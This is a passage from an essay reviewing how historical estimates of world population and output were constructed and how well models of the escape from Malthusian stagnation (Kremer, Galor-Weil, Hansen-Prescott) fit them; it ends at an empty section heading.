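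Alexander plotted the time world output took to double. It had shrunk for millennia, on a trend that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. Families had begun to have fewer children than they could afford. Extra output now went into tractors rather than supporting more people, and since a tractor can replace a farm worker but can't invent anything, growth settled at a steady rate. Alexander called the essay very speculative, and added that AI might restore the feedback loop by letting people turn money into researchers again.

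The dates fit well. Population growth peaked in 1963, and by Maddison's figures the growth rate of world output fell by more than a third after 1973. Alexander's chart makes the bend look sharper because it counts years back from 2020 on a scale that stretches the most recent decades, but the growth rates themselves also show the slowdown.

But the loop ties invention to population, which kept rising. There are 2.8 times as many people now as in 1960, so if productivity growth were still proportional to population, it would also be 2.8 times as fast, and incomes would be rising faster than ever. Instead, growth in output per person has fallen from 3.1 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 1.7 per cent now. Smaller families can explain why growth stopped heading for infinity, but not why it fell. Something else must have reduced each person's contribution. Alexander suggests that the easiest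 discoveries come first, but this effect would have to be large, because the share of people employed as researchers was rising at the same time.

The timing of the broken link is also a problem, because extra output had stopped going mainly into extra people well before 1960. Between 1820 and 1870 output per person was already growing faster than population, yet world population growth kept accelerating for another century. The main cause of the last and steepest stretch was medicine and sanitation, which cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, and by 1960 the fastest-growing populations were mostly in poor countries. Counting medicine as an invention keeps the loop, but the link that broke would then have run from knowledge to survival, with income playing little part.

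Alexander also concluded that the Industrial Revolution did not speed up total growth and only shifted the gains from population to income per person. For that to be true, the curve would have to be smooth through the eighteenth century, but Yakovenko's population data show a fourfold jump in that period.

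## How the long-run figures were made, and how far they can be trusted

Judging whether growth ran smoothly through the eighteenth century requires figures that nobody recorded at the time, and very few people have tried to estimate them for the whole world. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, considered two series of world output, one by the economist Brad DeLong (1998) and one begun by Angus Maddison. The two series are not independent, because DeLong took his income figures after 1820 from Maddison, and both men's early population figures come largely from the same popular atlas.

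### From old records to output per person

A few early governments collected enough tax data for historians to add up output more or less directly. Our World in Data lists England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. For most other places before the nineteenth century, historians divide wages by prices to see what a family could buy, and estimate from that how much food each person ate. They adjust for trade to get farm output per person, then use the share of people living in towns to estimate how much of the economy lay outside farming.

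In a made-up case, real wages fall by 20 per cent over a century. People eat 0.4 per cent less for every 1 per cent fall in wages, so farm output per person falls by 8 per cent. Meanwhile towns grow, and farming's share of total output falls from 75 to 70 per cent. Total output per person is then 0.92 × 75/70, or 98.6 per cent of its old level, so a historian who looked only at wages would have greatly overestimated the decline.

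The share of people living in towns is weak evidence of a country's output. Gregory Clark gives an English example in *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*. In the mid-sixteenth century only 3.5 per cent of the English lived in towns, which would normally suggest that 70 to 80 per cent worked in farming and other primary industries. But most craftsmen and traders lived in the countryside, and the occupations men stated in their wills put the share in primary industries at 60 per cent in 1570.

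Where the records are in money, historians must also remove inflation, and the result depends on which year's purchases they use to measure it. Suppose that in 1500 a family buys ten loaves at 1 penny each and one length of cloth at 10 pence. In 1800 it buys ten loaves at 4 pence each and six lengths of cloth at 10 pence each, so its spending has risen fivefold, from 20 to 100 pence. The 1500 basket costs 2.5 times as much in 1800, so by this measure the family's real consumption has doubled. The 1800 basket costs only 1.43 times as much as it would have in 1500, so by this measure real consumption has risen 3.5-fold. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual compromise, the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two price changes. In this example, it gives a 2.6-fold rise in real consumption.

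### Denmark in 1500

Maddison's figure for Denmark in 1500 is easy to follow from source to table. The Danish historian Svend Aage Hansen had estimated the country's output for every year back to 1818. Maddison joined that series to modern official statistics and set its level with an international comparison of prices for 1990. He then worked backwards one year at a time:

output per person last year = output per person this year / (1 + growth rate).

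This gave $1,274 for 1820, in 1990 dollars. For earlier centuries, a review of *The World Economy* quotes him as assuming that output per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820. Growth at that rate for 320 years multiplies income by 1.72. Dividing $1,274 by 1.72 gives about $740 for 1500, an estimate that uses no Danish evidence from before 1818.

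The income level in 1820 is also in dispute. Leandro Prados de la Escosura estimated past price levels from the relationship between prices and incomes since 1950, and his results imply only $645 per person for Denmark in 1820. Maddison, in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, dismissed them as too shaky. Prados's figure for 1820 and Maddison's growth rate cannot both be right, because together they imply that Danes in 1500 lived on $375 a year, less than the $400 Maddison considered bare subsistence.

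### How the benchmark year changes early incomes

Economists call the year of the price comparison the benchmark. An error in Maddison's 1990 benchmark carries over unchanged to every earlier year. Even a perfect comparison becomes less suitable the further back it is applied, because people in 1820 bought different things at different relative prices.

The choice of benchmark year can change the estimates substantially. When Bolt and colleagues projected a 2011 benchmark back to 1872, Swiss output per person came out more than 50 per cent above the American level. A direct comparison for 1872 put it a third below. For Western Europe in 1870, the first method gives output per person of $3,643 and the second gives $2,480, in 2011 dollars. Growth in output per person over the next 141 years is then 1.7 per cent a year by the first method and just under 2 per cent by the second. East Asia's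 1870 figure is nearly the same under both.

The Maddison Project, which took over the data after Maddison's death, used many benchmarks in its 2018 release but has since largely returned to the 1990 benchmark. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) tested three methods against independent comparisons between pairs of countries before 1940. The 1990 benchmark explained 65 per cent of the variation, and the other two methods about 57 per cent. The 2011 benchmark also made Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, possibly because oil was so expensive in 2011. The release they describe therefore keeps the 1990 benchmark, but uses 2011 prices for recent decades and corrects the ratio of American to British incomes.

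They also rejected the method with many benchmarks because it put too many countries below subsistence for long periods. That is sensible, but data screened this way can't then be used as evidence that incomes below subsistence were rare. Sometimes outside evidence supports the screening. China's official growth rates imply that its people lived below subsistence until 1979, but separate comparisons for 1825, 1840, 1912 and 1935 put them slightly above it.

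### The 2023 release

Maddison's original dataset had 158 figures for years before 1820, and the 2023 release has nearly 2,800. The evidence has grown somewhat less than the count, because the new release includes annual figures where the original had only one per half-century. Still, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre counts 13 countries with estimates that begin centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

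These longer series show isolated cases of growth before 1820, and also long declines, such as China's in the eighteenth century. As in Maddison's own figures, the world average began to accelerate only after 1820, and the timing differed greatly between regions. Output per person in Western Europe rose 43 per cent between 1820 and 1870, while in East Asia it was only 3 per cent higher in 1950 than in 1820.

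The figures for 1820 are rough estimates, and some remain so for decades afterward. Bolt and van Zanden grade the data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (a range of proxies), and no region's data for 1820 score better than 3. For sub-Saharan Africa, they give the same figure of $800 per person for 1820, 1850 and 1870. The data do not reach grade 1 for every region until 1950.

### Where the world's past population comes from

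For the earliest periods, researchers still use estimates that Edward Deevey, an American ecologist, made in 1960. He multiplied guessed densities of hunters and gatherers by the area he thought they occupied. DeLong's table repeats one of his results, 3.34 million people, to all three digits.

Figures for later periods mostly go back to the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who also made historical atlases, and Richard Jones. It gives a population for each country or region every 50 or 100 years, often from 400 BC or earlier. McEvedy and Jones admitted to some guesswork: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

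The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones had filled the gaps in their population estimates. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. For 35 per cent of countries, they used the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. Rounding adds more uncertainty. They put Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, but even if both rounded figures are correct, it could have grown by anything from just under 20 to about 60 per cent.

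Maddison used the atlas for nearly everything before 1500 because he thought it was the most detailed and best documented source. He revised it where he could, changing 23 per cent of the figures for the year 1000 and 40 per cent of those for 1500. HYDE (the History Database of the Global Environment), which maps past population and land use, also draws on the atlas.

The various compilations of world population agree closely, but as DeLong noted, that does not make them correct. According to Guinnane, the atlas agrees with earlier compilations largely because its authors made it agree. A stronger reason to trust the figures is that errors for single countries partly cancel in a world total. They cancel less when one guess has been copied to several neighbours, because the copies are all wrong in the same direction.

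McEvedy and Jones chose a low population figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted the steadily rising curve they expected. Their atlas therefore cannot be used to show that early population followed such a curve, an objection the researcher Ben Garfinkel has raised to claims of continuous acceleration. Their estimates of 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000 imply growth of 0.04 per cent a year, while Maddison's higher figure for the year 1 implies only about 0.015 per cent.

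They also estimated how many people a region could support from the kind of economy it had. That weakens the test by Ashraf and Galor, who found that societies with a longer history of farming were denser in 1500 but hardly richer. The densities in that test come from the atlas, which may show more people in some places because farming there was advanced, so the density result could be circular as well as the income result. Guinnane did not rerun that test, but he did rerun one by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian on whether the potato raised population. Economists had split many of the atlas's African regions into separate countries, and when he dropped these, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Oddly, it remained significant when he dropped the split regions on every continent.

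### Income inferred from population

Maddison's income estimates begin in the year 1, but DeLong wanted a series covering a million years. In a fuller version of his notes, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), he wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air".

He noticed that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each additional percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more output per person. He used this relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. This gives about $340 per person for the Stone Age, when population hardly grew, and $607 for around 1700, when it was growing faster.

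The slope he used is plausible. By his formula, a doubling of income from $340 to $680 raises population growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, and Bouscasse and colleagues' two estimates for England are roughly 0.2 and 0.6. But the formula assumes Malthus's model, so the resulting incomes cannot be evidence for that model. They also exaggerate acceleration. If population growth speeds up for any reason, such as fewer epidemics, the formula gives a rise in income as well, and both increases make total output appear to speed up.

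### Clark's attack on the $400 floor

Clark called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "fictions". Of the 27 incomes that Maddison gave for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Nearly every country was well above that by 1820, so the figures automatically show growth in between. Clark wrote that if Maddison had put subsistence at $700, the figures would have shown no growth between the year 1 and 1820.

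He also argued that $400 is too low. He estimated that it buys 0.75 kilograms of bread a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes or fuel. The median among the hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators studied by anthropologists is 2,340 calories, much of it from meat. If 40 per cent of people worked, each for 300 days a year, an income of $400 also implies that an unskilled labourer earned enough to buy about 1.5 kilograms of bread a day. English farm labourers in the 1440s earned enough to buy 9 kilograms a day.

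The argument from wages may lead to implausibly high estimates of early incomes. On the same assumptions, a wage of 9 kilograms a day implies an English income of about $2,300 in the 1440s, over a third more than Maddison's $1,706 for the United Kingdom in 1820. Clark might accept this, since he doubts that England grew much in those centuries. But the figure halves if labourers found work on only 150 days a year, and the number of days they worked is central to the dispute over English wages.

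Maddison had already explained in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* why he distrusted wages. The best-known English series covered building workers, who were 5 per cent of the workforce in 1700, and it had no wage figures for 82 of the years between 1500 and 1800. Wages also leave out rent, profit and the food that many families grew for themselves. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, complained that Clark rejected Maddison's painstaking estimates because they did not fit the logic of a Malthusian economy. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged Clark's own chart of income since 1000 BC "largely made up".

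Skeletons provide a check on income estimates that doesn't require wage or price data. DeLong puts the average man in pre-industrial farming societies at about 63 inches (160 centimetres), and concludes that people were desperately poor. Clark gives a median of 166 centimetres for societies before the year 1000, close to the 168 of Englishmen around 1820, and concludes that people cannot have been as poor as Maddison thought. Height depends on disease as well as food, so it is a poor guide to income in dollars. But DeLong found no consistent trend in heights between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, Clark's figures hardly show one either, and both agree that living standards had risen little by then.

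### Light, and the goods that price indexes miss

Figures for the years after 1800 have a different fault. A price index tracks the cost of things that people bought at both dates, and works badly when something better replaces them. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), William Nordhaus measured this problem for lighting. People buy candles, oil and electricity to get light, so he calculated the price of light itself.

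He made some of the measurements at home. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes him burning 9 kilograms of wood with a light meter beside the fire and then lighting a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his results in lumens (a measure of brightness) per watt of energy used.

| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
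| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale-wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

The last two rows show how a price index can miss a fall in the cost of light. Someone who switched to a fluorescent bulb got 4.8 times as much light from each unit of electricity. If the price of electricity stayed the same, the electricity for a given amount of light cost 79 per cent less, but an index that follows the price of electricity would record no change.

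Nordhaus also expressed the price of light in hours of work, which avoids price indexes. A thousand lumen-hours, a little more than a 60-watt filament bulb gives in an hour, took 58 hours of labour to obtain in the Palaeolithic, about 5 hours in 1800 and roughly half a second in 1992. The labour required fell about elevenfold over more than ten thousand years, then by a factor of tens of thousands in less than two hundred.

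He concluded that conventional methods had understated the growth of lighting output since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. A factor of 900 would arise, for example, if the official price of lighting tripled while the true price fell to a three-hundredth of its original level. Over 192 years, the range is equivalent to an error of 3.6 to 3.9 per cent a year. In a separate British series in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, lighting became about a thousand times more efficient between 1700 and 2000.

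Few things have improved as much as light. The figures for the whole economy can't be off by a factor of 900, because the average income of 1820 would then have been worth little more than a dollar a year in 2011 prices. Some error must remain, however, and Martin Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, argues that official statistics still understate growth.

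DeLong made a rough correction for new goods for the whole world. He judged that about three-quarters of spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If only a quarter of today's range was available then, the range has grown fourfold, so he multiplied income growth since 1800 by four. He called the series without this correction "ex-Nordhaus".

| DeLong's world output per person | Growth per year, 1 to 1800 | Multiple, 1800 to 2000 | Growth per year, 1800 to 2000 |
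|---|---|---|---|
| Without new goods | 0.03% | 8.5 | 1.1% |
| With new goods | 0.03% | 34 | 1.8% |

DeLong admitted that the number four was somewhat arbitrary. The size of the gain depends on how well old goods substitute for new ones. In a standard model of consumer choice, it is 4^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how readily people switch between goods when relative prices change. DeLong's fourfold gain corresponds to a σ of 2. If σ is 3, the gain is only twofold, and if σ is 5, it is 1.4-fold.

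His table also shows that he added the same amount, about 0.7 percentage points, to growth in every year after 1800 and nothing before. This method builds in a single jump in growth at 1800, so the corrected series cannot show whether new goods have been arriving faster over time. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis for forecasters, used the uncorrected series.

### How far the errors could shrink the break

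Some of these errors make the break around 1820 look too small. If Clark is right that early people were richer than Maddison thought, growth before 1820 was even slower. If price indexes have missed new goods since then, growth after 1820 was even faster.

Other errors make the break look too large. Incomes in 1820 may have been higher than Maddison estimated, which would move some of the growth to the earlier period. New goods also appeared before 1820, including printed books, spectacles and cheap cotton cloth. The table below shows the effect of large errors of each kind, starting from Maddison's incomes for the years 1 and 1820 and the 13.7-fold rise since.

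| Assumption | Growth of output per person, 1–1820 | Growth, 1820–2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 0.022% | 1.3% | 60 |
| New goods add a fourfold gain, all after 1820 | 0.022% | 2.0% | 90 |
| Incomes in 1820 were twice as high | 0.060% | 0.97% | 16 |
| New goods add a fourfold gain, all before 1820 | 0.098% | 1.3% | 13 |
| Incomes in 1820 were twice as high, and new goods add a fourfold gain, all before 1820 | 0.137% | 0.97% | 7 |

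Even in the last row, which combines two extreme errors and ignores every new good since 1820, growth is seven times as fast after 1820 as before. The argument that modern growth, traced backwards, soon takes incomes below subsistence also needs no estimate from before 1950. In Bolt and van Zanden's series, world output per person rose from $3,351 in 1950 to $14,700 in 2016, an average of 2.3 per cent a year. At that rate it would have been $700, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, in about 1880. If people can survive on half as much, the date is about 1849.

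Comparisons between shorter periods before 1820 are less reliable. A figure that is wrong by a factor of two changes the average growth rate by only 0.04 percentage points a year over eighteen centuries, but by 0.22 points over the 320 years from 1500 to 1820. In Maddison's estimates, Western Europe's output per person grew by 0.13 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.14 per cent between 1500 and 1820. According to *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* (Felice, 2014), newer research puts European output per person in 1500 above $1,000, where Maddison had $771. With $1,000 in 1500 and Maddison's other figures unchanged, the rates become 0.18 and 0.06 per cent, which means growth slowed after 1500.

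The acceleration in world productivity after 1500 is harder to remove by revising the estimates, because it shows up mainly in population. For population to have grown at the same rate before and after 1500, the world would have needed about 610 million people in 1500, 40 per cent more than Maddison's 438 million. Historians disagree widely about the population of the Americas before Columbus, but even the range of early estimates for North America north of Mexico, from 1.2 to 18 million, covers only a tenth of that gap.

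## Models of the escape from Malthus, 1988 to 2025

World productivity growth seems to have sped up for centuries before 1800 while population was rising, and many economists think the larger population caused the speed-up. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a population twice as large contains twice as many potential inventors, and that everyone can use what they invent. Ester Boserup gave a different reason in 1965, that crowding forces farmers to adopt new methods. In 1988 Ronald Lee combined Boserup's idea with Malthus's in a model where better technology lets population grow and a larger population improves technology.

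*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) sets out Lee's equations, in which each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology. Growth can therefore accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, kept Lee's loop but rejected Boserup's reason for it. If hardship drove people to invent, rising incomes should have slowed invention, but over most of history incomes and invention rose together. Kremer relied instead on the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that the design of a plough takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

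### Kremer's loop

The simplest version of the model has two assumptions. The first is that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. The growth rate of productivity is then proportional to population:

productivity growth = k × L,

where L is the number of people and k is each person's contribution. The second is Malthus's assumption that population grows until it has absorbed every gain. With fixed land, population then grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by the land share α, so

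population growth = (k/α) × L.

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1, the curve von Foerster and colleagues had fitted without any economic theory. If technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of population size, population would also grow at a fixed rate.

If ideas eventually cross borders, the model does not imply that populous countries are more advanced than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies from all over the world.

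Crowding could in principle reduce invention by making people too poor to experiment. Kremer calculated that with land's share of output at one-third, this would happen only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income.

### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, mostly using McEvedy and Jones's population figures, whose reliability is a separate question. In the simplest regression, each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points a year faster. The table compares the growth rates implied by that slope with those in Kremer's data.

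| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year implied by the slope | Growth per year in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

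The match from the year 1 to 1900 is good for so simple a rule, although the table leaves out the centuries of plague and conquest when population shrank. The match is poor for the ancient world, where population grew about thirteen times as fast after 5000 BC as the slope implies, and five times as fast after 1000 BC. These misses barely affect the regression because all the early growth rates are close to zero, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that the rule holds for the first farmers.

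Kremer had some answers to this. When he gave longer periods more weight, the relationship was statistically significant in every sample that ended after 4000 BC. He also pointed out that random errors in the data would weaken the pattern. If a historian underestimates the population at some date, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly.

He then estimated the scale exponent from the data. When he weighted longer periods more heavily, the estimate was 1.03 for the whole record and 1.22 for the data up to 1960. The latter has a standard error of 0.112, so anything from about 1.0 to 1.4 is consistent with the shorter record. For the unweighted data, his table lists 1.43 for the whole record and 0.91 up to 1960, but he seems to have swapped the two columns. With an exponent of 1.43, the formula gives growth of nearly 4 per cent a year in the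 1980s, about twice the actual rate, so 1.43 cannot be the best fit to data that include that decade. All four estimates are well above zero and imply a singularity.

An exponent near 1 does not prove that people were the cause, because each invention might have made the next one easier regardless of how many people there were. Kremer showed that this could produce the same population curve, but only if the growth rate of technology rose with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. That rules out the possibility that technology alone drove its own growth with the same strength throughout history, but not that this effect weakened recently. Kremer thought a recent weakening implausible because modern invention owes so much to systematic science.

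Some other variable that rose alongside population might have caused the faster growth. The calendar year alone predicts growth badly because growth rates rose so unevenly. Kremer found that a variable growing exponentially at the right speed could predict growth as well as population does, but he couldn't think of a plausible candidate. Researchers have only one world history, and dividing it into more dates cannot settle which variable was the cause.

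### Regions cut off by the rising sea

Isolated societies provide a separate test. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors and its technology should have advanced fastest.

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off.

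Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. Adding Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

The odds are less impressive if land area matters for other reasons. Large landmasses are likely to have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and Ashraf and Galor used the number of such species to predict when farming began. A region could then advance early because it had wheat and cattle, even if the number of inventors made little difference. Tasmania's lost tools are harder to explain that way, and fit the idea that a small group struggles to keep skills alive. But they come from a population of a few thousand, and may be weak evidence about a world of several hundred million.

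Kremer also used the model to predict population density. He assumed that every region started with the same density in 10,000 BC and chose k/α to match the Old World in 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | Actual people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
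| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density, and the gap may have been larger, because Kremer used a low estimate of the American population. Matching the Old World also required each billion people to add 3.35 percentage points to yearly growth, over six times the slope in his world regression. With that slope, the Old World's population of 407 million would have been growing by 1.4 per cent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in about 1573. Kremer suggested that his starting population for 10,000 BC might have been too low, and that the regions differed in land quality and date of separation. The ranking of the regions, unlike the calibrated densities, is some evidence for his loop.

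### From more people to richer people

The simple loop produces ever faster growth of technology and population but no growth in income per person, because population rises immediately to absorb every gain. In a fuller version, Kremer let population take time to respond. As technology improves faster, population must grow faster to keep pace, and in Malthus's theory it does so only if people are better off, so income per person slowly rises.

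The rise in income can be large when births and deaths respond weakly to income. Even with the stronger of the two responses that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England, income would have to nearly triple to raise population growth from 0.1 to 1.0 per cent a year. Eventually technology advances faster than population can grow, and income growth takes off.

To make population growth slow down in his model, Kremer assumed that it rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones. He cited studies suggesting that better-paid parents value their time more and invest more in education. He therefore assumed the demographic transition, although the loop triggers it by raising income.

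What happens next depends on whether inventing gets harder. Kremer adopted a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

yearly increase in A = k × L^ψ × A^φ.

A is productivity, ψ measures how strongly invention depends on the number of people, and φ measures how much existing technology helps with new invention. If φ is 1, the growth rate of productivity depends on the number of people, so it keeps rising as long as population does. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of people produce a smaller percentage gain each year. With population growing steadily at rate n, productivity growth then settles at

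ψ × n / (1 − φ).

Kremer looked for values of ψ and φ that would match both the long acceleration and modern growth. He assumed productivity growth of 2 per cent a year, population growth of 1 per cent and a land share of one-third, and got a ψ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. With these values, productivity grows at twice the rate of population in the long run, however large the population is. This may explain why growth has not sped up with population since 1960, which is the main difficulty for Scott Alexander's version of the loop. The equation also implies that productivity growth would eventually fade if population stopped growing. But Kremer assumed steady modern growth to find φ, so his value is not evidence that growth has become steady.

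The loop also doesn't easily explain the size of the change around 1820. By Maddison's figures, the world's average population was about 1.8 times as large in 1820–1870 as in 1500–1820, but productivity growth, calculated from the same figures with a constant land share, was almost four times as fast. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, each person's contribution to productivity growth must have roughly doubled.

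Kremer found no break in 1800 when he tested the whole record, but he did find one when he left out the data after 1960. He thought it plausible that inventors had become more productive around 1800, either because society had changed or because a group of related inventions had become possible at the same time. His model describes gradual acceleration, but he allowed that there may also have been a jump. Later models give different reasons for such a jump.

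### Schooling and smaller families

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, explain the jump by schooling. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if farming methods never change, but when methods change quickly, parents' knowledge goes out of date and children who can read and judge unfamiliar methods have an advantage. The economist Theodore Schultz had made this argument about farmers in 1964. Good evidence for it comes from India, where new crop varieties in the Green Revolution raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

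Parents in the model have limited time, so better-educated children mean fewer of them. Once a family is comfortably above subsistence,

children per adult = share of time spent on children / time needed per child.

Suppose adults spend 30 per cent of their time on children, and a child without schooling takes 15 per cent of an adult's time. Each adult then has two children, and because each child has only one parent in the model, population doubles every generation. If schooling raises the time needed per child to 30 per cent, each adult has one child and population stops growing.

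In the model, technology improves faster when there are more people and when they are better educated. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, so nobody provides it, and population growth absorbs the gains much as Malthus described. But the population still grows slowly, and progress speeds up with it until schooling becomes worthwhile even in a society that has none. Education then speeds up progress, which makes education even more valuable, and the stagnant equilibrium no longer exists.

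So the cause builds up gradually until the economy switches from one regime to another. At first, higher incomes let families who had been near subsistence have more children, and population growth rises. It falls only when that effect is exhausted and schooling continues to spread.

The English record fits the later part of this sequence well. Galor and Weil cite estimates that people born in 1801–1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born in 1852–1856 averaged 5.2, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Fertility in England and Wales kept rising until 1871. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in 1901–1910.

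The main objection is that mass schooling came too late to have started the Industrial Revolution. Britain already had steam engines and cotton mills when children were getting barely two years of school. Galor and Weil acknowledge that many of the new machines also replaced skilled workers with unskilled ones, but they argue that any period of rapid change raises the value of education while people adjust. Their mechanism explains why growth lasted and families shrank more convincingly than it explains why growth began.

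Smaller families cannot have been a precondition either. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that industrialisation required at least six difficult steps, including a demographic transition. But he dates the last step to about 1700, more than 170 years before English fertility began to fall.

Economists have proposed several other causes for that fall, and Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, reviews how well each fits the evidence. One is rising income, which would lower fertility if richer parents prefer to have fewer children and spend more on each. But fertility peaked at nearly the same time in England (1871) and Germany (1875), although British output per person was then about 70 per cent higher than Germany's by Maddison's figures. A second is better pay for women, because time away from work then means more lost pay. A third is that parents stop relying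 on their children for support.

Falling death rates may also have started the decline in birth rates, since parents who expect more of their children to survive need fewer births. France fits this theory better than England does. Between the 1740s and the 1840s, life expectancy rose from 25 to 40 years in France, and birth rates fell much earlier than in England. English life expectancy rose from 33 to 40 over the same century, but fertility kept rising. France was also poorer than England and industrialised later, so its early decline is hard to explain by income or fast-changing technology. Probably no single cause started the decline everywhere.

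Galor and Weil do not apply their model to today's poor countries, which can import medicine and machines and whose populations have grown faster than Europe's ever did.

The model also implies that if population keeps rising after the transition, education and the rate of technical progress keep rising too, and that growth is steady only once population stops growing. The slowdown since the 1960s, while population was still rising, does not fit this.

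### From farms to factories

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) models an economy that can produce goods in two ways and escapes from Malthus when the second becomes worth using. Neither population nor schooling speeds up invention in the model. The first way, the Malthus technology, is like a family farm and needs land, labour and capital. The second, the Solow technology, is like a factory and needs only labour and capital. (Robert Solow developed the standard model of modern growth.) Because factories need no land, doubling their workers and machines doubles their output, and a growing population no longer lowers income per person.

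A factory is profitable only if its output covers the wages and cost of capital that farms pay. Suppose a bundle of workers and tools costs 10 bushels of grain to hire, and a factory can use it to make goods worth only 8 bushels, so nobody builds the factory. On the farms, population growth absorbs every gain and holds wages down, so the cost of the bundle stays the same. If factory productivity rises by 1.2 per cent a year, as in Hansen and Prescott's simulation, the factory breaks even after 19 years. As long as factory methods keep improving, somebody will eventually adopt them.

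In the simulation, the economy shifts from almost all farms to almost all factories over three generations of 35 years. Growth rises during this switch between regimes because people move from farming, where methods improve by only 0.09 per cent a year, to factories, where methods improve faster. The rate of improvement within each sector stays the same throughout.

The declining importance of land supports this account. Hansen and Prescott found that American farmland was worth 88 per cent of a year's national output in 1870 and only 9 per cent in 1990. The fall in England's land share before 1860, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute mainly to coal, also supports it and covers the right period.

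Hansen and Prescott did not explain why fertility fell. They assumed that population growth rises until living standards have doubled, then declines, and stops when living standards reach 18 times their original level. They wrote that their theory "is silent as to why this occurs".

More seriously, the model requires rapid progress in a technology that nobody is using. At 1.2 per cent a year, factory methods would have become about two billion times more productive between the year 1 and 1800, even though there were no factories where people could improve them. Slower early progress would avoid this problem, but then something must have made it speed up, and that is the change that needs explaining.

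Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) applied the model to English data for 1245–1845 in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*. They concluded that the switch could not have come much before the eighteenth century. Farm productivity had peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which gave newer methods time to catch up. Plagues mattered too, because they made labour scarce and wages high, which made factories less profitable.

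But they set factory productivity to reach the break-even level for the first time in 1745, and to grow by about 0.4 per cent a year initially and about 1 per cent from the late nineteenth century. The date of the Industrial Revolution and the later acceleration are therefore inputs to their calculation. The claim that an earlier switch was unrealistic is hard to test without a measure of how good factory methods were before anyone used them.

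### Rewards for inventors

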